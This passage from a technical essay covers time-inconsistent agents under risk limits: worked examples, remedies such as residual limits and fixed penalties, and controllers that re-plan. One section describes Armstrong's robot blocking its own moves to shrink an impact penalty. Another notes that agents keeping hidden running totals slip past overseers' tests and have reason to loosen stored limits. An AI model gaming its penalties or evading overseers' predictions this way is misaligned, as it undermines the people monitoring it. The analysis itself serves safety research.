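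An equilibrium can be much worse than the original plan. In the five-stage example, each gamble fails with probability 0.1, which is exactly the limit, and the reward falls from 5 at the first stage to 1 at the last. At the last stage, the agent will gamble, because a single gamble meets the limit. At the fourth stage, it must wait, because gambling at both stages would raise the probability of failure to 0.19. By the same reasoning, it must also wait at the first three stages, so it gambles only at the last stage, for a reward of 1.

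| Agent | Stages at which it gambles | Expected reward | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | All five, until it fails | 13.1 | 0.41 |
| Sophisticated | Only the last | 1 | 0.10 |
| Resolute | Only the first | 5 | 0.10 |

The sophisticated agent stays within the risk limit, which the naive agent breaks, but it gets only a fifth of the reward that the resolute agent gets at the same risk. It would give up as much as 4 in reward to be able to bind its later choices. Choosing by lottery wouldn't help, because at its last decision the agent would still use all the risk the limit allows.

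*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* reports Pollak's finding that naive and sophisticated consumers make the same choices if their utility is the logarithm of consumption. Suppose a person has 190 units to spend over three years, with Strotz-style weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4. The naive person consumes 100 and plans to divide the rest into 50 and 40. A year later the weights for the remaining two years are 1 and 0.5, so the person consumes 60 and leaves 30. The sophisticated person foresees consuming two thirds of whatever is left in the second year. With logarithmic utility, this only adds a constant to the total being maximised, so the best first-year consumption is still 100. The sophisticated person would still give up some consumption to enforce the division into 50 and 40.

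### A traveller who makes a pointless detour

Osogami and Morimura constructed an example in which a naive agent ends up with a result that is worse in every case than one it could have had. A traveller goes from A to C by way of either B or B′. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise, and the traveller learns which only on reaching B or B′. The travel times in minutes are as follows:

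| Road | Normal traffic | Busy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 10 |
| A to B′ | 10 | 10 |
| B′ to B | 5 | 5 |
| B to C | 50 | 110 |
| B′ to C | 60 | 70 with probability 0.8, otherwise 150 |

The traveller minimises the expected journey time while keeping the entropic risk measure, ERM(X) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γX)], at or below 130 minutes, where X is the journey time and γ = 0.1. This measure weights long journeys heavily.

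| Plan from A | Expected minutes | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | 72.0 | 104.0 |
| A–B′–C | 75.2 | 127.8 |
| A–B′–B–C | 77.0 | 109.0 |
| Go to B′; take B′–B–C if normal, B′–C if busy | 71.2 | 127.8 |
| Go to B′; take B′–C if normal, B′–B–C if busy | 81.0 | 109.1 |

The fourth plan is the best because it uses the traffic news at B′. If traffic is normal, re-solving at B′ confirms the plan, since going through B takes 65 minutes in total instead of 70. If traffic is busy, the planned road from B′ to C now has an entropic risk of 143.9, which exceeds the limit. The road through B is certain to take 125 minutes in total, so the traveller must choose it instead.

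The naive traveller therefore takes A–B′–B–C in either kind of traffic. This route always takes five minutes longer than A–B–C, which was available from the start and met the limit. The sophisticated traveller foresees the detour and takes A–B–C, with an expected time of 72.0 minutes. The resolute traveller follows the original plan, with an expected time of 71.2 minutes. Foresight recovers 5 of the 5.8 minutes that the naive traveller loses, and binding oneself to the plan saves only the remaining 0.8.

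A limit on failure probability leads to the same choices. Suppose the probability of taking more than 130 minutes must be at most 0.05. The original plan meets this limit because it is late with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But once the traveller is at B′ in busy traffic, the planned road is late with probability 0.2, which exceeds the limit.

*When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) gives two further versions on the same roads. In one, there is no limit, and the traveller minimises the average time in the worst fifth of cases. The original plan achieves 96 minutes. In busy traffic, the planned road has a worst-fifth average of 160 minutes, against 125 through B, so the naive traveller again makes the detour and ends with 125 as judged from A. The sophisticated traveller takes A–B–C and gets 120. Foresight therefore recovers only 5 of the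 29 minutes lost by re-planning, while binding the traveller to the original plan would recover the other 24 as well.

In the other version, which limits the variance to 360, the detour is weaker evidence against re-planning. A–B–C is still five minutes faster than the detour, but its variance is 576, so the traveller could never have chosen it under the original limit. A sophisticated traveller who can't commit has no acceptable plan, because going through B′ also leads to a variance of 576.

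### When an optimal plan stays optimal

Osogami and Morimura give one condition on the objective and one on the limit that rule out such reversals. Let fₙ(Y) be the value at step n of a plan with result Y, and let hₙ(Y) be 1 if the plan meets the limit at that step and 0 if it doesn't.

The condition on the objective concerns two plans, Y and Z. If Z will be at least as good as Y in every situation that can arise at the next step, and better in some, then Z must already be better now:

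if fₙ(Y) ≤ fₙ(Z) with certainty, and fₙ(Y) < fₙ(Z) with positive probability, then fₙ₋₁(Y) < fₙ₋₁(Z) with positive probability.

The last phrase allows for the possibility that the situation at step n − 1 may be uncertain when viewed from an earlier step. Osogami and Morimura call an objective with this property optimality-consistent. Expected totals, the entropic risk measure and the probability of reaching a fixed target all have it. Variance, quantiles and the average over the worst cases don't.

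The condition on the limit is that a plan that meets it now will also meet it in every situation that the plan can lead to:

hₙ₋₁(Y) ≤ hₙ(Y) with certainty.

A ceiling on the highest possible cost satisfies this, because new information can't raise the highest cost that is still possible. As the storm example shows, a limit on failure probability generally doesn't, unless the permitted probability is zero.

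Osogami and Morimura state that these two conditions together guarantee time consistency, but their proof has a gap. It replaces part of the plan with a better continuation without checking that the changed plan would have met the limit at the start. Suppose a limit applies only at first. Any plan that meets it now will meet it later, so the condition holds, yet an agent may well change its plan once the limit is gone. The proof works if we add the converse, that a plan that meets the limit in every situation it can lead to must also meet it now. A ceiling on the highest possible cost satisfies the converse too.

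The conditions are necessary only for a guarantee that covers every problem. If there is no limit, the objective must be optimality-consistent, or the agent will depart from its earlier plan in some problem. Likewise, if all plans score equally on the objective, the limit must satisfy its own condition. Even when the conditions fail, the agent may still follow its plan in a particular problem. For example, if the risky action failed with probability 0.1 in a storm instead of 0.5, the agent would plan to take it in all weather and would do so after re-solving.

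For objectives with a known floor, Osogami and Morimura also give a single test that is both necessary and sufficient. It treats every plan as acceptable when none meets the limit. Choose a number ω below every possible value of the objective, and score each plan by

(fₙ − ω) · hₙ,

so that a plan that breaks the limit scores 0. The agent is time-consistent in every problem exactly when this score is optimality-consistent. The storm example fails the test with ω = −1. Always taking the safe action scores 1 in both kinds of weather, while the original plan scores 0 in a storm and 1 in calm weather. Yet at the start the original plan scores 2 and the safe one only 1.

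### Is a time-inconsistent agent irrational?

Osogami and Morimura regard the traveller's detour as evidence that a rational agent shouldn't use such a limit at all. They also cite George Ainslie's example of someone who values a winter coat less each spring and more each autumn. A trader with steady preferences can profit every year by buying the coat in spring and selling it back at a higher price in autumn.

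Both arguments depend on how the agent re-plans as well as on what it wants. The naive traveller makes the detour, but a sophisticated or resolute one with the same objective and limit doesn't. The coat trade similarly requires that the owner fail to foresee the repurchase or ignore it. The arguments therefore show that naive re-planning leads to losses, not that every agent with a time-inconsistent objective will lose.

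However, foresight isn't always enough. In the five-stage example, the sophisticated agent is certain to receive 1 and the resolute agent is certain to receive 5, with the same probability of failure. The complaint against the naive traveller therefore also applies to the sophisticated agent, but not to the resolute agent.

Some changes of plan are also improvements. Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, study investors who always look a fixed distance ahead, much as banking regulators calculate risk over ten days or a year. Each day, these investors take one more future day into account. Cohen and Elliott assume the investors are naive, because investors who considered tomorrow's choices would also have to consider tomorrow's horizon, and repeating this would extend the horizon until the problem disappeared.

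Cohen and Elliott compare the plan chosen today with the course of action the investor ends up taking, valuing both by today's standard. The plan is time-consistent if the two values are equal, and they call it dependable if the eventual course is worth at least as much. An investor with a moving horizon can be dependable without being time-consistent, because later plans use options the investor hadn't yet considered. The naive agent in the storm example fails both tests because, by its original standard, its plan was worth 1.0 and its eventual course was worth 0.9. It had considered every option at the start, so no change could have improved its plan by that standard.

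The main objection to resolute choice is that it requires an agent to act against its present judgement. Strotz thought it irrational to keep obeying a plan merely because it was once optimal. Osogami and Morimura illustrate the problem with a second traveller, who starts at B′ just as the first arrives there in busy traffic. In the version with a variance limit, both travellers have the same roads ahead, the same objective and the same variance limit for the rest of the trip. The second rejects the direct road as too risky, but a resolute first traveller takes it because of a plan made at A. It is hard to see why the road should be acceptable to only one of them.

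Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that the risks an agent has already faced can matter to what it chooses now. He therefore rejects consequentialism, the principle that an agent should choose at each point as if the problem had begun there. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, explain Peter Hammond's result that an agent that keeps to its plans and also obeys this principle must, under mild conditions, maximise expected utility. An agent with other preferences has to either give up its plans, as the naive agent does, or give up consequentialism, as the resolute agent does.

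According to Machina, when an agent has borne a risk that didn't come about, the agent has consumed that risk, but it can still be relevant to later choices. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. After the toss, the losing child asks for another, on the grounds that the mother still prefers a toss to giving the treat outright. The mother can reasonably refuse, because that child has already had a fair chance.

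This reply fits the five-stage example well. An agent that has survived the first gamble has already used up the risk its limit allowed, so it has a reason to stop that an agent starting at the second stage lacks. The reply is less persuasive in a storm, where the resolute agent justifies a 50% chance of failure by the caution it would have shown in calm weather. Whether that caution justifies the risk depends on the purpose of the limit, as it did for the fleet operator and the passenger.

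Gul and Lantto accept Machina's reply only in part. Suppose that all the options at a later point were already available at the start, and that they include the one the agent considered best at the start. In their view, that option should still be among the agent's best, because the agent has lost and gained nothing on the way. They suggest that Machina's story of the mother depends on fairness and may matter less for choice under uncertainty. Their restriction doesn't settle the storm example, though, because a 50% chance of failure wasn't an option before the agent knew the weather.

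### A robot that would pay to restrict itself

Work on AI safety also considers agents that would give up reward now to limit their own choices later. Stuart Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* defines time inconsistency this way. Armstrong expects agents to be consistent in this sense outside game theory and anthropics, the study of reasoning about one's own existence.

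The argument concerns impact measures, penalties that discourage an AI system from causing large side effects. Armstrong examines a version that penalises a robot for changing its ability to pursue some other goal. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty at each step depends on the difference between acting and doing nothing for that step.

The robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and its penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red one. It starts 7 squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and brings the robot within 3 squares of the red one. A 46-step detour stays farther away, which reduces the penalty, but the reward counts for less because it arrives later.

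Armstrong then gives the robot a third option, blocking its own moves towards the red button for a number of turns. It incurs a single penalty for the lost ability, and can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalties because its position no longer affects its ability to reach the red one. This can reduce the total penalty. Suppose the ability to reach a button n squares away is worth 0.8ⁿ. Moving from 7 squares away to 3 raises this value from 0.21 to 0.51, so that stretch alone incurs a penalty of 0.30. Giving up the ability completely incurs a penalty of only 0.21.

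Armstrong finds that the penalty creates a similar incentive when it compares the robot with its initial state or with a robot that never acted. A reply to the post argues that this incentive may sometimes be welcome, if the agent gives up general power and keeps only the narrow ability it needs for its task.

The storm agent gives something up to prevent a choice it would otherwise make. The robot has no interest in the red button, so it would never have made the moves it blocks. It blocks them only to change how the penalty measures its abilities. Armstrong's definition therefore covers agents that would have kept to their plans anyway, so an agent's willingness to give something up to restrict itself is not enough to show that it would otherwise have changed its mind.

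## Ways to make a risk limit hold through re-planning

A resolute agent keeps to its first plan even when it would now choose a different one. Another way is to change the problem the agent solves later so that the original plan is still optimal. The later problem must then include information about the other branches or the risk already taken, which the current state and the original limit leave out.

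Five remedies give different results in the storm-and-calm example, where the limit on the probability of failure is 0.1 and the agent learns the weather before it acts. The table leaves out lotteries.

| What the agent applies once it knows the weather | In a storm | In calm weather | Expected payment | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A residual limit of 0.5 in a storm and 0 in calm weather | Risky | Safe | 1.0 | 0.05 |
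| The original limit of 0.1 in either weather | Safe | Risky | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| A ban on any possible failure | Safe | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed price between 10 and 20 per failure | Risky | Safe | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| A limit of 0.1 on a risk measure built up stage by stage | Safe | Safe | 0 | 0 |

### Carrying the residual limit forward

Chow and Pavone, in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, make the limit part of the state. At each step the agent chooses an action and also sets a new limit for every state that could come next. Suppose the current limit is r and the action causes an immediate failure with probability f. If the agent reaches state s′ without failing with probability p(s′), the new limits r(s′) must satisfy

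f + Σ p(s′) · r(s′) ≤ r.

Each new limit must be at least the smallest failure probability that the agent can achieve from that state, since no plan could meet a lower one. Among the combinations that satisfy these conditions, the agent picks the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of continuing. This is again Bellman's equation, applied to pairs of state and limit.

In the storm example, the agent starts with a risk limit of 0.1 to divide between the two kinds of weather. Taking the risky action in both would exceed that limit, so the agent assigns 0.5 to the storm and 0 to calm weather. In the five-stage task, where each gamble fails with probability 0.1, it assigns 0 to every stage after the first gamble.

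The storm plan leaves half of the original limit unused. In their later paper, Chow and Pavone give a formula, which they call the risk-to-go, that also passes on the unused part. If R(s) is the failure probability of the optimal plan from state s onward, the new limit is

r(s′) = r + R(s′) − R(s).

Here R is 0.05 at the start, so the limit becomes 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.55 in a storm and 0.1 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.05 in calm weather. Neither is high enough to change the plan. Their weighted average is exactly 0.1, so an agent that reached both limits would still respect the original one. Chong and colleagues' formula lacks this property because it gives limits of 1 and 0.056.

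In the squander-or-save example, Chow and Pavone apply their formula to a plan to save whether or not the person wins the lottery. This gives limits of 0.165 after a win and 0.315 otherwise, and under those limits the person saves in both cases. But that plan isn't the best one at the start. When applied to the best plan that doesn't randomize, the formula gives limits of 1.02 after a win and 0.22 otherwise, and the winner squanders as planned. Carrying the limit forward preserves the original plan, including any part that seems unreasonable.

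The main drawback is computation, because the stored limit can take any value in a continuous range and the agent has to choose a new limit for each possible next state at every step. The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If storms have a probability of 0.3 instead of the modeled 0.1, an agent with a stored limit of 0.5 for storms fails with probability 0.15.

Carpentier and colleagues store more than a single number. Their agent remembers the probability law of the state, which lists every state that the plan could have reached by now, with its probability. In a storm, this agent still plans for a 10% chance of storm and a 90% chance of calm. It finds the best rule for both and then carries out the part that applies to storms. If μ is the law at step t, the lowest achievable expected cost is

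Vₜ(μ) = min over rules of { expected cost at step t + Vₜ₊₁(μ′) },

where μ′ is the law that the chosen rule produces at the next step. At the end, the cost is infinite if the law breaks the limit. The law doesn't depend on the agent's luck, so the agent can calculate it in advance once it has a policy. With two kinds of weather the law is a single number, but with 1,000 states it is 999 numbers, and with a continuous state it is generally infinite-dimensional. A residual limit reduces all this to one number for the branch the agent is in.

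### The same limit in every state

A designer may instead require the plan to meet the original limit in every state it can reach. In the storm example, this rules out the 50% risk in a storm, so the requirement suits an operator who promises every passenger a risk of at most 10%.

This requirement doesn't stop risk from building up. In the five-stage task, a plan to gamble now and then wait meets the limit at every remaining stage, no matter when the agent makes the plan. An agent that re-solves at every stage therefore still gambles at all five. The requirement satisfies Osogami and Morimura's condition on limits, so this change of plan is an example of the gap in their proof.

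Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) found in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the same difficulty can keep a learning algorithm from settling on a policy. They wanted a policy that fixes one action per state and is optimal in every state, subject to the limit. In their example, an agent stands between a hazard on its left and a second position on its right. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and the opposite way otherwise. From the second position it reaches its goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the first. Each step adds a penalty of 1, even on a trip that ends in the hazard, so going left always has the lower expected penalty. The limit on the probability of reaching the hazard is 0.85.

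| Direction now | Direction on later visits | Probability of reaching the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.89 |
| Left | Right | 0.82 |
| Right | Left | 0.73 |
| Right | Right | 0.59 |

If the current policy is to go right, going left once would keep the risk at 0.82, so the algorithm changes the policy to left. But always going left has a risk of 0.89, so the algorithm changes it back and keeps alternating. An agent that re-planned on every visit would go left each time, expecting to go right on the next visit, and would reach the hazard 89% of the time. A residual limit prevents this because, after going left once and coming back, the agent has a limit of about 0.71, and going left again carries a risk of at least 0.82.

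Lee and colleagues instead have the algorithm keep a record of its earlier tests and stop using any action that has ever exceeded the limit under a policy it tried. Their practical version estimates the probability of failure within one step, two steps and so on up to a fixed horizon, and rejects an action if any of these estimates is above the limit. In a larger test, where an agent moved around a grid beside a cliff, the ordinary algorithm classified unsafe policies as safe for a wide range of limits around 0.8. The new version settled on a policy and stayed within the limit. It loses some performance, because it can reject actions that would have been within the limit under the final policy.

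### A limit on every path

Haviv preferred limits that hold on every possible path. A plan meets such a limit at the start exactly when it meets the limit in every state it can reach, so the plan never becomes unacceptable later. But on any single path the agent either fails or doesn't, so a limit on the probability of failure becomes a ban on all failure, and the storm agent earns nothing.

The requirement is milder when the limit applies to a long-run share of time. Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of squander or save in which both winners and non-winners have the option of buying a yacht. The limit permits winners to buy one, because their own share of time broke stays within it, but doesn't permit non-winners to. The probability of winning doesn't change this, whereas under the limit on the average, that probability allowed the winner to squander everything.

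But a limit that must hold on every path can be impossible to meet. In Haviv's example, chance alone sends half of all runs into a chain that exceeds the limit, so no policy is acceptable. Chong and colleagues note that Haviv pointed out this problem but offered no solution.

### A fixed price for failure

An agent can also do without a limit and treat failure as a cost. It maximises

E[reward] − λ · P(failure)

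and never recalculates the price λ. Since this is an expected utility, the agent has no reason to abandon its plan later, as with a fixed target. In the storm example, the risky action is worth 10 − 0.5λ in a storm and 1 − 0.1λ in calm weather. At any price between 10 and 20, the agent takes it only in a storm. In the five-stage task, any price between 40 and 50 makes the agent gamble at the first stage and then stop. At a price of 45, for example, the first gamble is worth 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 and the second 4 − 4.5 = −0.5.

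The agent stores only one number, the penalty on risk, which is the same in every state and needs no updating. Recalculating the penalty to meet the original limit of 0.1 whenever the agent learned something would be equivalent to re-solving the problem each time. The agent would need a penalty of at least 20 in a storm and would act safely, but it could set the penalty to zero in calm weather, because even the risky action meets the limit then.

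A penalty for failure sets how much reward each failure subtracts, but it doesn't cap the number of failures. With a penalty of 15, the agent takes the risky action in every storm, however common storms are. Small errors in the penalty can matter too, since lowering it from just above 10 to just below 10 raises the probability of failure from 0.05 to 0.14. At exactly 10, the agent is indifferent about taking the risky action in calm weather, so it also has to remember how often the best lottery takes that action there.

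Some plans are not optimal under any penalty per unit of time broke. In squander or save, with a 10% chance of winning, squandering adds about 21 units of enjoyment per unit of time broke and buying the yacht adds 50. A penalty low enough to make squandering worthwhile therefore also makes the person buy the yacht, which breaks the limit. If the penalty is above 50, the person does neither. Expected enjoyment is then 12, compared with 14 for the best plan without lotteries, but the winner saves, which most people would find more sensible.

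### Risk measures built up stage by stage

A different approach is to change how the agent measures risk. Let Rₖ be the risk from stage k onward and dₖ the cost at that stage that counts towards the limit. A stage-by-stage measure is

Rₖ = dₖ + ρ(Rₖ₊₁),

where ρ is a one-step risk measure such as the expectation or conditional value-at-risk. Chow and Pavone explain in what sense such measures are time consistent. If two plans have the same costs up to some later stage, and one is no riskier than the other in every situation at that stage, then it is no riskier now. They cite a theorem that, under weak assumptions, every measure with this property has the stage-by-stage form.

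However, an agent can use a consistent measure and still change its plan. The storm agent does so even though failure probability is a stage-by-stage measure, being an average of later averages. An agent that minimises a stage-by-stage measure keeps to its plan, but if the measure only serves as a limit, the limit still has to change along the way. Chow and Pavone therefore combine the two remedies by replacing the weighted average in the rule for residual limits with ρ.

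Stage-by-stage measures can also make an agent much more cautious. One of Chow and Pavone's examples is the mean plus a penalty for results worse than the mean. In its simplest form, it is

ρ(Z) = E[Z] + E[max(Z − E[Z], 0)].

Let Z be 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. The original storm plan fails with probability 0.05, so applying the measure once to the whole plan gives 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0975, just within a limit of 0.1. Applied stage by stage, the measure first gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in a storm and 0 in calm weather. These values have a mean of 0.075, so applying the measure to them at the start gives 0.075 + 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.075) = 0.1425. The plan now breaks the limit, although its probability of failure is the same. Without lotteries, every other plan that takes any risk also breaks it. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* similarly concludes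 that time consistency conflicts with several desirable properties of classical risk measures.

### Controllers that re-plan at every step

Engineers face these problems in model predictive control, a method for controlling systems such as vehicles and heating. At every step the controller measures the state, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, then plans again. If it applies a risk limit to each newly measured state, it may find no acceptable plan. A gust of wind, for example, can push a vehicle so close to a boundary that every plan exceeds the limit. Engineers want recursive feasibility, which means that if the controller can find an acceptable plan now, it can find one at every later step.

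Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, describe two common solutions. One is to leave enough margin to absorb any disturbance, which generally works only if disturbances have a known maximum size. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) warns that an overly cautious margin can leave no permitted states for the controller to plan with. The other solution is to switch to a recovery procedure when no acceptable plan exists, but the controller then usually loses its strict guarantee.

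Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, limit the probability of failure over an entire mission. Before adopting a new plan, their controller calculates the probability that the old plan would stay safe from the current state to the end of the mission. The new plan must be safe with at least γ times that probability, where γ is at most 1. The old plan always meets this condition, so an acceptable plan always exists. Dividing the mission's limit equally among the steps would be simple but strict, since each step of a 100-step mission with a 10% limit could have a failure probability of only 0.1%.

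Because the rule applies in every situation where the controller might re-plan, each change of plan multiplies the mission's overall probability of safety by at least γ. If the first plan is safe with probability S₀, the whole mission is safe with probability at least S₀ times the product of all the γs. With γ = 1, the rule reduces to residual limits taken from the old plan. In the storm example, a new plan would then have to be safe with probability at least 0.5 in a storm and 1 in calm weather.

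Wang and Gros tested the method on missions of 11 steps, with S₀ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99 for each of the ten re-plans, which guarantees each mission at least an 88.63% probability of staying safe. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% stayed safe. They attribute the difference to their check, which requires each plan to withstand every one of many randomly drawn sequences of disturbances. The rule probably contributes too. It compares each plan with the previous one and not with the required minimum, so a plan that is safer than necessary raises the standard for the next.

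### Limits that refer to the starting time

Hewing and colleagues keep the limit tied to the start of the task. For each later step k, they require

P(state at step k is permitted | state at the start) ≥ p.

One controller splits the measured state into a planned part and an error caused by disturbances. A fixed correction rule acts on the error, so the error's distribution doesn't depend on the plans the controller chooses. The designer can therefore work out in advance how far the error is likely to stray by each step, and the controller keeps the planned part at least that far inside the permitted region.

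When the controller re-plans, it starts the planned part of the state from the value the last plan gave it, not from the measured state. The measured state affects only the cost that the controller minimises, which is why Hewing and colleagues call the method indirect feedback. The rest of the last plan, extended by one step, always satisfies the constraints, so the controller always has an acceptable plan. A run of unfavourable disturbances doesn't tighten the constraints, because the calculation at the start already allowed for it.

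Hewing and colleagues simulated a moving object that had to return to a target while keeping its speed at or below 3 with at least 80% probability at each step. They ran each controller 1,000 times for 100 steps, then repeated the test with an actuator only a fifth as strong as the controllers were designed for. The percentages are the share of runs that broke the speed limit at the step with the most violations.

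| Use of the measured state | Violations, correct model | Average cost, correct model | Violations, weak actuator | Average cost, weak actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the plan | 10.3% | 10.41 | 21.7% | 130.10 |
| Indirect feedback | 8.0% | 7.76 | 19.8% | 91.22 |
| Planned part reset to the measured state when possible | 6.9% | 7.71 | 11.0% | 145.68 |
| Indirect feedback plus a penalty for predicted violations | Not tested | Not tested | 11.3% | 116.87 |

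With a correct model, every controller kept the violation rate well below the permitted 20%. With the weak actuator, indirect feedback came close to the limit because its constraints don't adjust when the real object drifts from the plan. Penalizing predicted violations largely solved this and preserves the guarantee when the model is correct, but it raised the control cost. The limit applies to each step separately, so the share of runs with a violation at some point in 100 steps can be far higher than 20%.

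More recent work extends the approach. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) limits the probability of a violation at any time during the task. The designer computes the margins in advance, so the controller does no extra calculations while it runs. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the violation probability with measures such as conditional value-at-risk, which also reflect how severe the violations are. It proves that the actual state meets the limit if the planned part stays below the limit by at least the risk of the error. This guarantee holds even though conditional value-at-risk isn't time consistent, because the controller never applies the limit afresh to a later state. The risk of the error is usually hard to calculate exactly, so designers may have to estimate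 it by simulation.

*Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) presents a controller that plans from the measured state when that state allows an acceptable plan and uses indirect feedback otherwise. Its guarantee restarts at each measured state that allows an acceptable plan. If a limit on the whole mission restarted in this way, risk could add up, as it does in the five-stage task.

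### Keeping the stored limit

These methods don't ensure that the agent keeps using what it has stored. If Wang and Gros's controller restarts halfway through a mission as if the rest were a new one, it has no old plan to compare with and begins again with the original allowance. Similarly, the guarantee of Hewing and colleagues requires the planned part to continue from the last plan. Resetting it to the measured state worked well in their simulations, but guaranteeing the limit then requires stronger assumptions about the disturbances.

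An agent that can change its own stored limit may also have a reason to do so, because a looser limit never lowers the best expected reward from a given state and often raises it. In calm weather, the storm agent would gain 1 by raising its limit from 0 to 0.1, and it could not tell from the weather or its available actions that 0 is the right limit. A fixed penalty per failure gives the agent no such reason. If it judges its options with a penalty of 15 per failure, changing the penalty cannot lead it to better actions by that standard. Its designers could still undo this remedy by adjusting the penalty midway to meet the original limit.

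## What an overseer can predict from the current state

An agent that keeps a running total or a residual limit acts on information that an overseer may not have. At the second stage of Xu and Mannor's two-stage example, the agent takes the safe action a if it won the first stage and the gamble b if it lost. Suppose an overseer watches many runs but sees only the state and the action. The agent takes a in half of the runs and b in the other half, so its choice looks random to this overseer. An overseer who also knew the running total could predict every action.

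### How much the running total explains

Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty in bits. If an agent takes each action a with probability pₐ, the entropy is −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ, which is 1 for two equally likely actions and 0 for a certain one. Let A be the action in a given state at a given step, and C the running total. Then

H(A) = I(A; C) + H(A | C).

H(A) is the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't know the total, I(A; C) is the part that knowing the total removes, and H(A | C) is the part that remains. In the two-stage example, knowing the total removes all of the uncertainty, which is one bit. It also removes all of the uncertainty for any fixed target if the agent follows a deterministic policy based on the state, the time and the total.

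Under a chance constraint, the agent's action can remain uncertain even to an observer who knows both the state and the total so far. When the agent must reach its target with probability at least 0.6, it takes action a when ahead, and takes action b with probability 0.4 when behind. An observer who knows only the state sees b in 20% of runs. Knowing the total as well removes about a third of the uncertainty. The rest comes from the agent's own randomization, which no record of the past can predict.

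An overseer who models the agent as a coin toss will also misjudge its results. Three policies for the second stage look the same from outside:

| Policy at the second stage | Share of runs with b | Expected total | Chance of reaching the target | Chance of ending at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a when ahead, b when behind | 50% | −0.25 | 75% | 25% |
| A fair coin, whatever the total | 50% | −0.25 | 50% | 12.5% |
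| b when ahead, a when behind | 50% | −0.25 | 25% | 0% |

The overseer would correctly predict the frequency of gambles and the average total, but would expect half as many of the worst outcomes as actually occur.

### Tests that begin from a fresh start

Suppose a tester places the agent directly in the second stage with a total of 0 and a target of 0. The agent has already met its target, so it takes a. After 1,000 such trials without a gamble, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence, by a standard calculation, that the rate of gambling is below 0.3%. This bound is correct for fresh starts, but in full runs the agent gambles half the time.

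Running the whole task from the beginning helps only if the trials reach the shortfalls in which the agent gambles. If it gambles only after losing ten even bets in a row, and such a streak occurs in one run out of 1,024, a hundred full trials have a 9% chance of including one. The tester would need about 3,070 trials for a 95% chance. An operator with a million runs would see the gambling nearly 1,000 times.

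Starting trials with the running total already set to different values is more efficient. If an agent follows the optimal policy for a fixed target, testing every combination of state, time and total is enough, because the order of past rewards makes no difference. A trained agent may respond to other features of its history, so a tester should also reach the same total in different ways. The tested totals also need to be close enough together. In the two-stage example, a tester who tried only shortfalls of 0 and 2 could miss the gamble that the agent takes at 1.

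### Sudden changes near a target or deadline

The agent in this example takes a if it needs exactly 0 and b if it needs 0.01. The switch to gambling is sudden, so an overseer who watches for a gradual change will get no warning.

Similar switches occur in agents that have no target but stop when they run out of some resource. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant whose user leaves once satisfaction, b, falls to zero. The assistant maximises the total change in b and has three options. Asking for more detail always adds 1 to b. Giving a moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise subtracts 20. Giving a very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise subtracts 100.

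The moderate answer has the highest average, 7, against 4.5 for the detailed one. But the assistant can't lose more satisfaction than the user has left. In the last round, the two answers are therefore worth

moderate: 9 − 0.1 · min(b, 20), and detailed: 9.5 − 0.05 · min(b, 100).

If b is 10, these come to 8 and 9, so the assistant gives the detailed answer. The values are equal at b = 50, and above that the assistant gives the moderate answer. Increasing the penalty for a very bad reaction from 100 to 1,000 would not change the assistant's choice at b = 10, because it would still lose only 10.

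The agent's choice also depends on how many rounds are left. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with few resources tends to seek risk near the end of its task but, under certain conditions, puts survival first when the end is far away. In one of their calculations, the agent stops choosing the risky action when the horizon grows from 100 to 200 rounds. An overseer who knew the user's satisfaction but not the number of rounds left could therefore predict the wrong action.

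### What to record, and what an interruption can change

Four records matter most for prediction. In each row below, the two cases differ only in the item in the first column.

| Record | One case | Another case |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Target 0, total 1: takes a | Target 2, total 1: takes b |
| Running total | Target 0, total 1: takes a | Target 0, total −1: takes b |
| Time left | Low resources, last round: takes the risky action | Low resources, hundreds of rounds left: protects its resources |
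| Residual limit | Calm weather, limit 0: acts safely | Calm weather, limit 0.1: takes the risky action |

The residual limit is the hardest to reconstruct afterwards, because it depends on what the plan would have done in other branches. The overseer also needs to know whether the agent keeps that limit or applies the original one again. Finally, the overseer needs to know whether a failure has already occurred, because the agent may then have no reason left to avoid danger.

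These records help only if they match what the agent uses. Suppose the agent in the two-stage example gets the sign of its total wrong with probability e. When it makes this error, it gambles when ahead and plays safe when behind, so its overall chance of success is 0.75 − 0.5e. If the sign is wrong half the time, the agent succeeds half the time, and an overseer with an accurate log correctly predicts only half of its actions.

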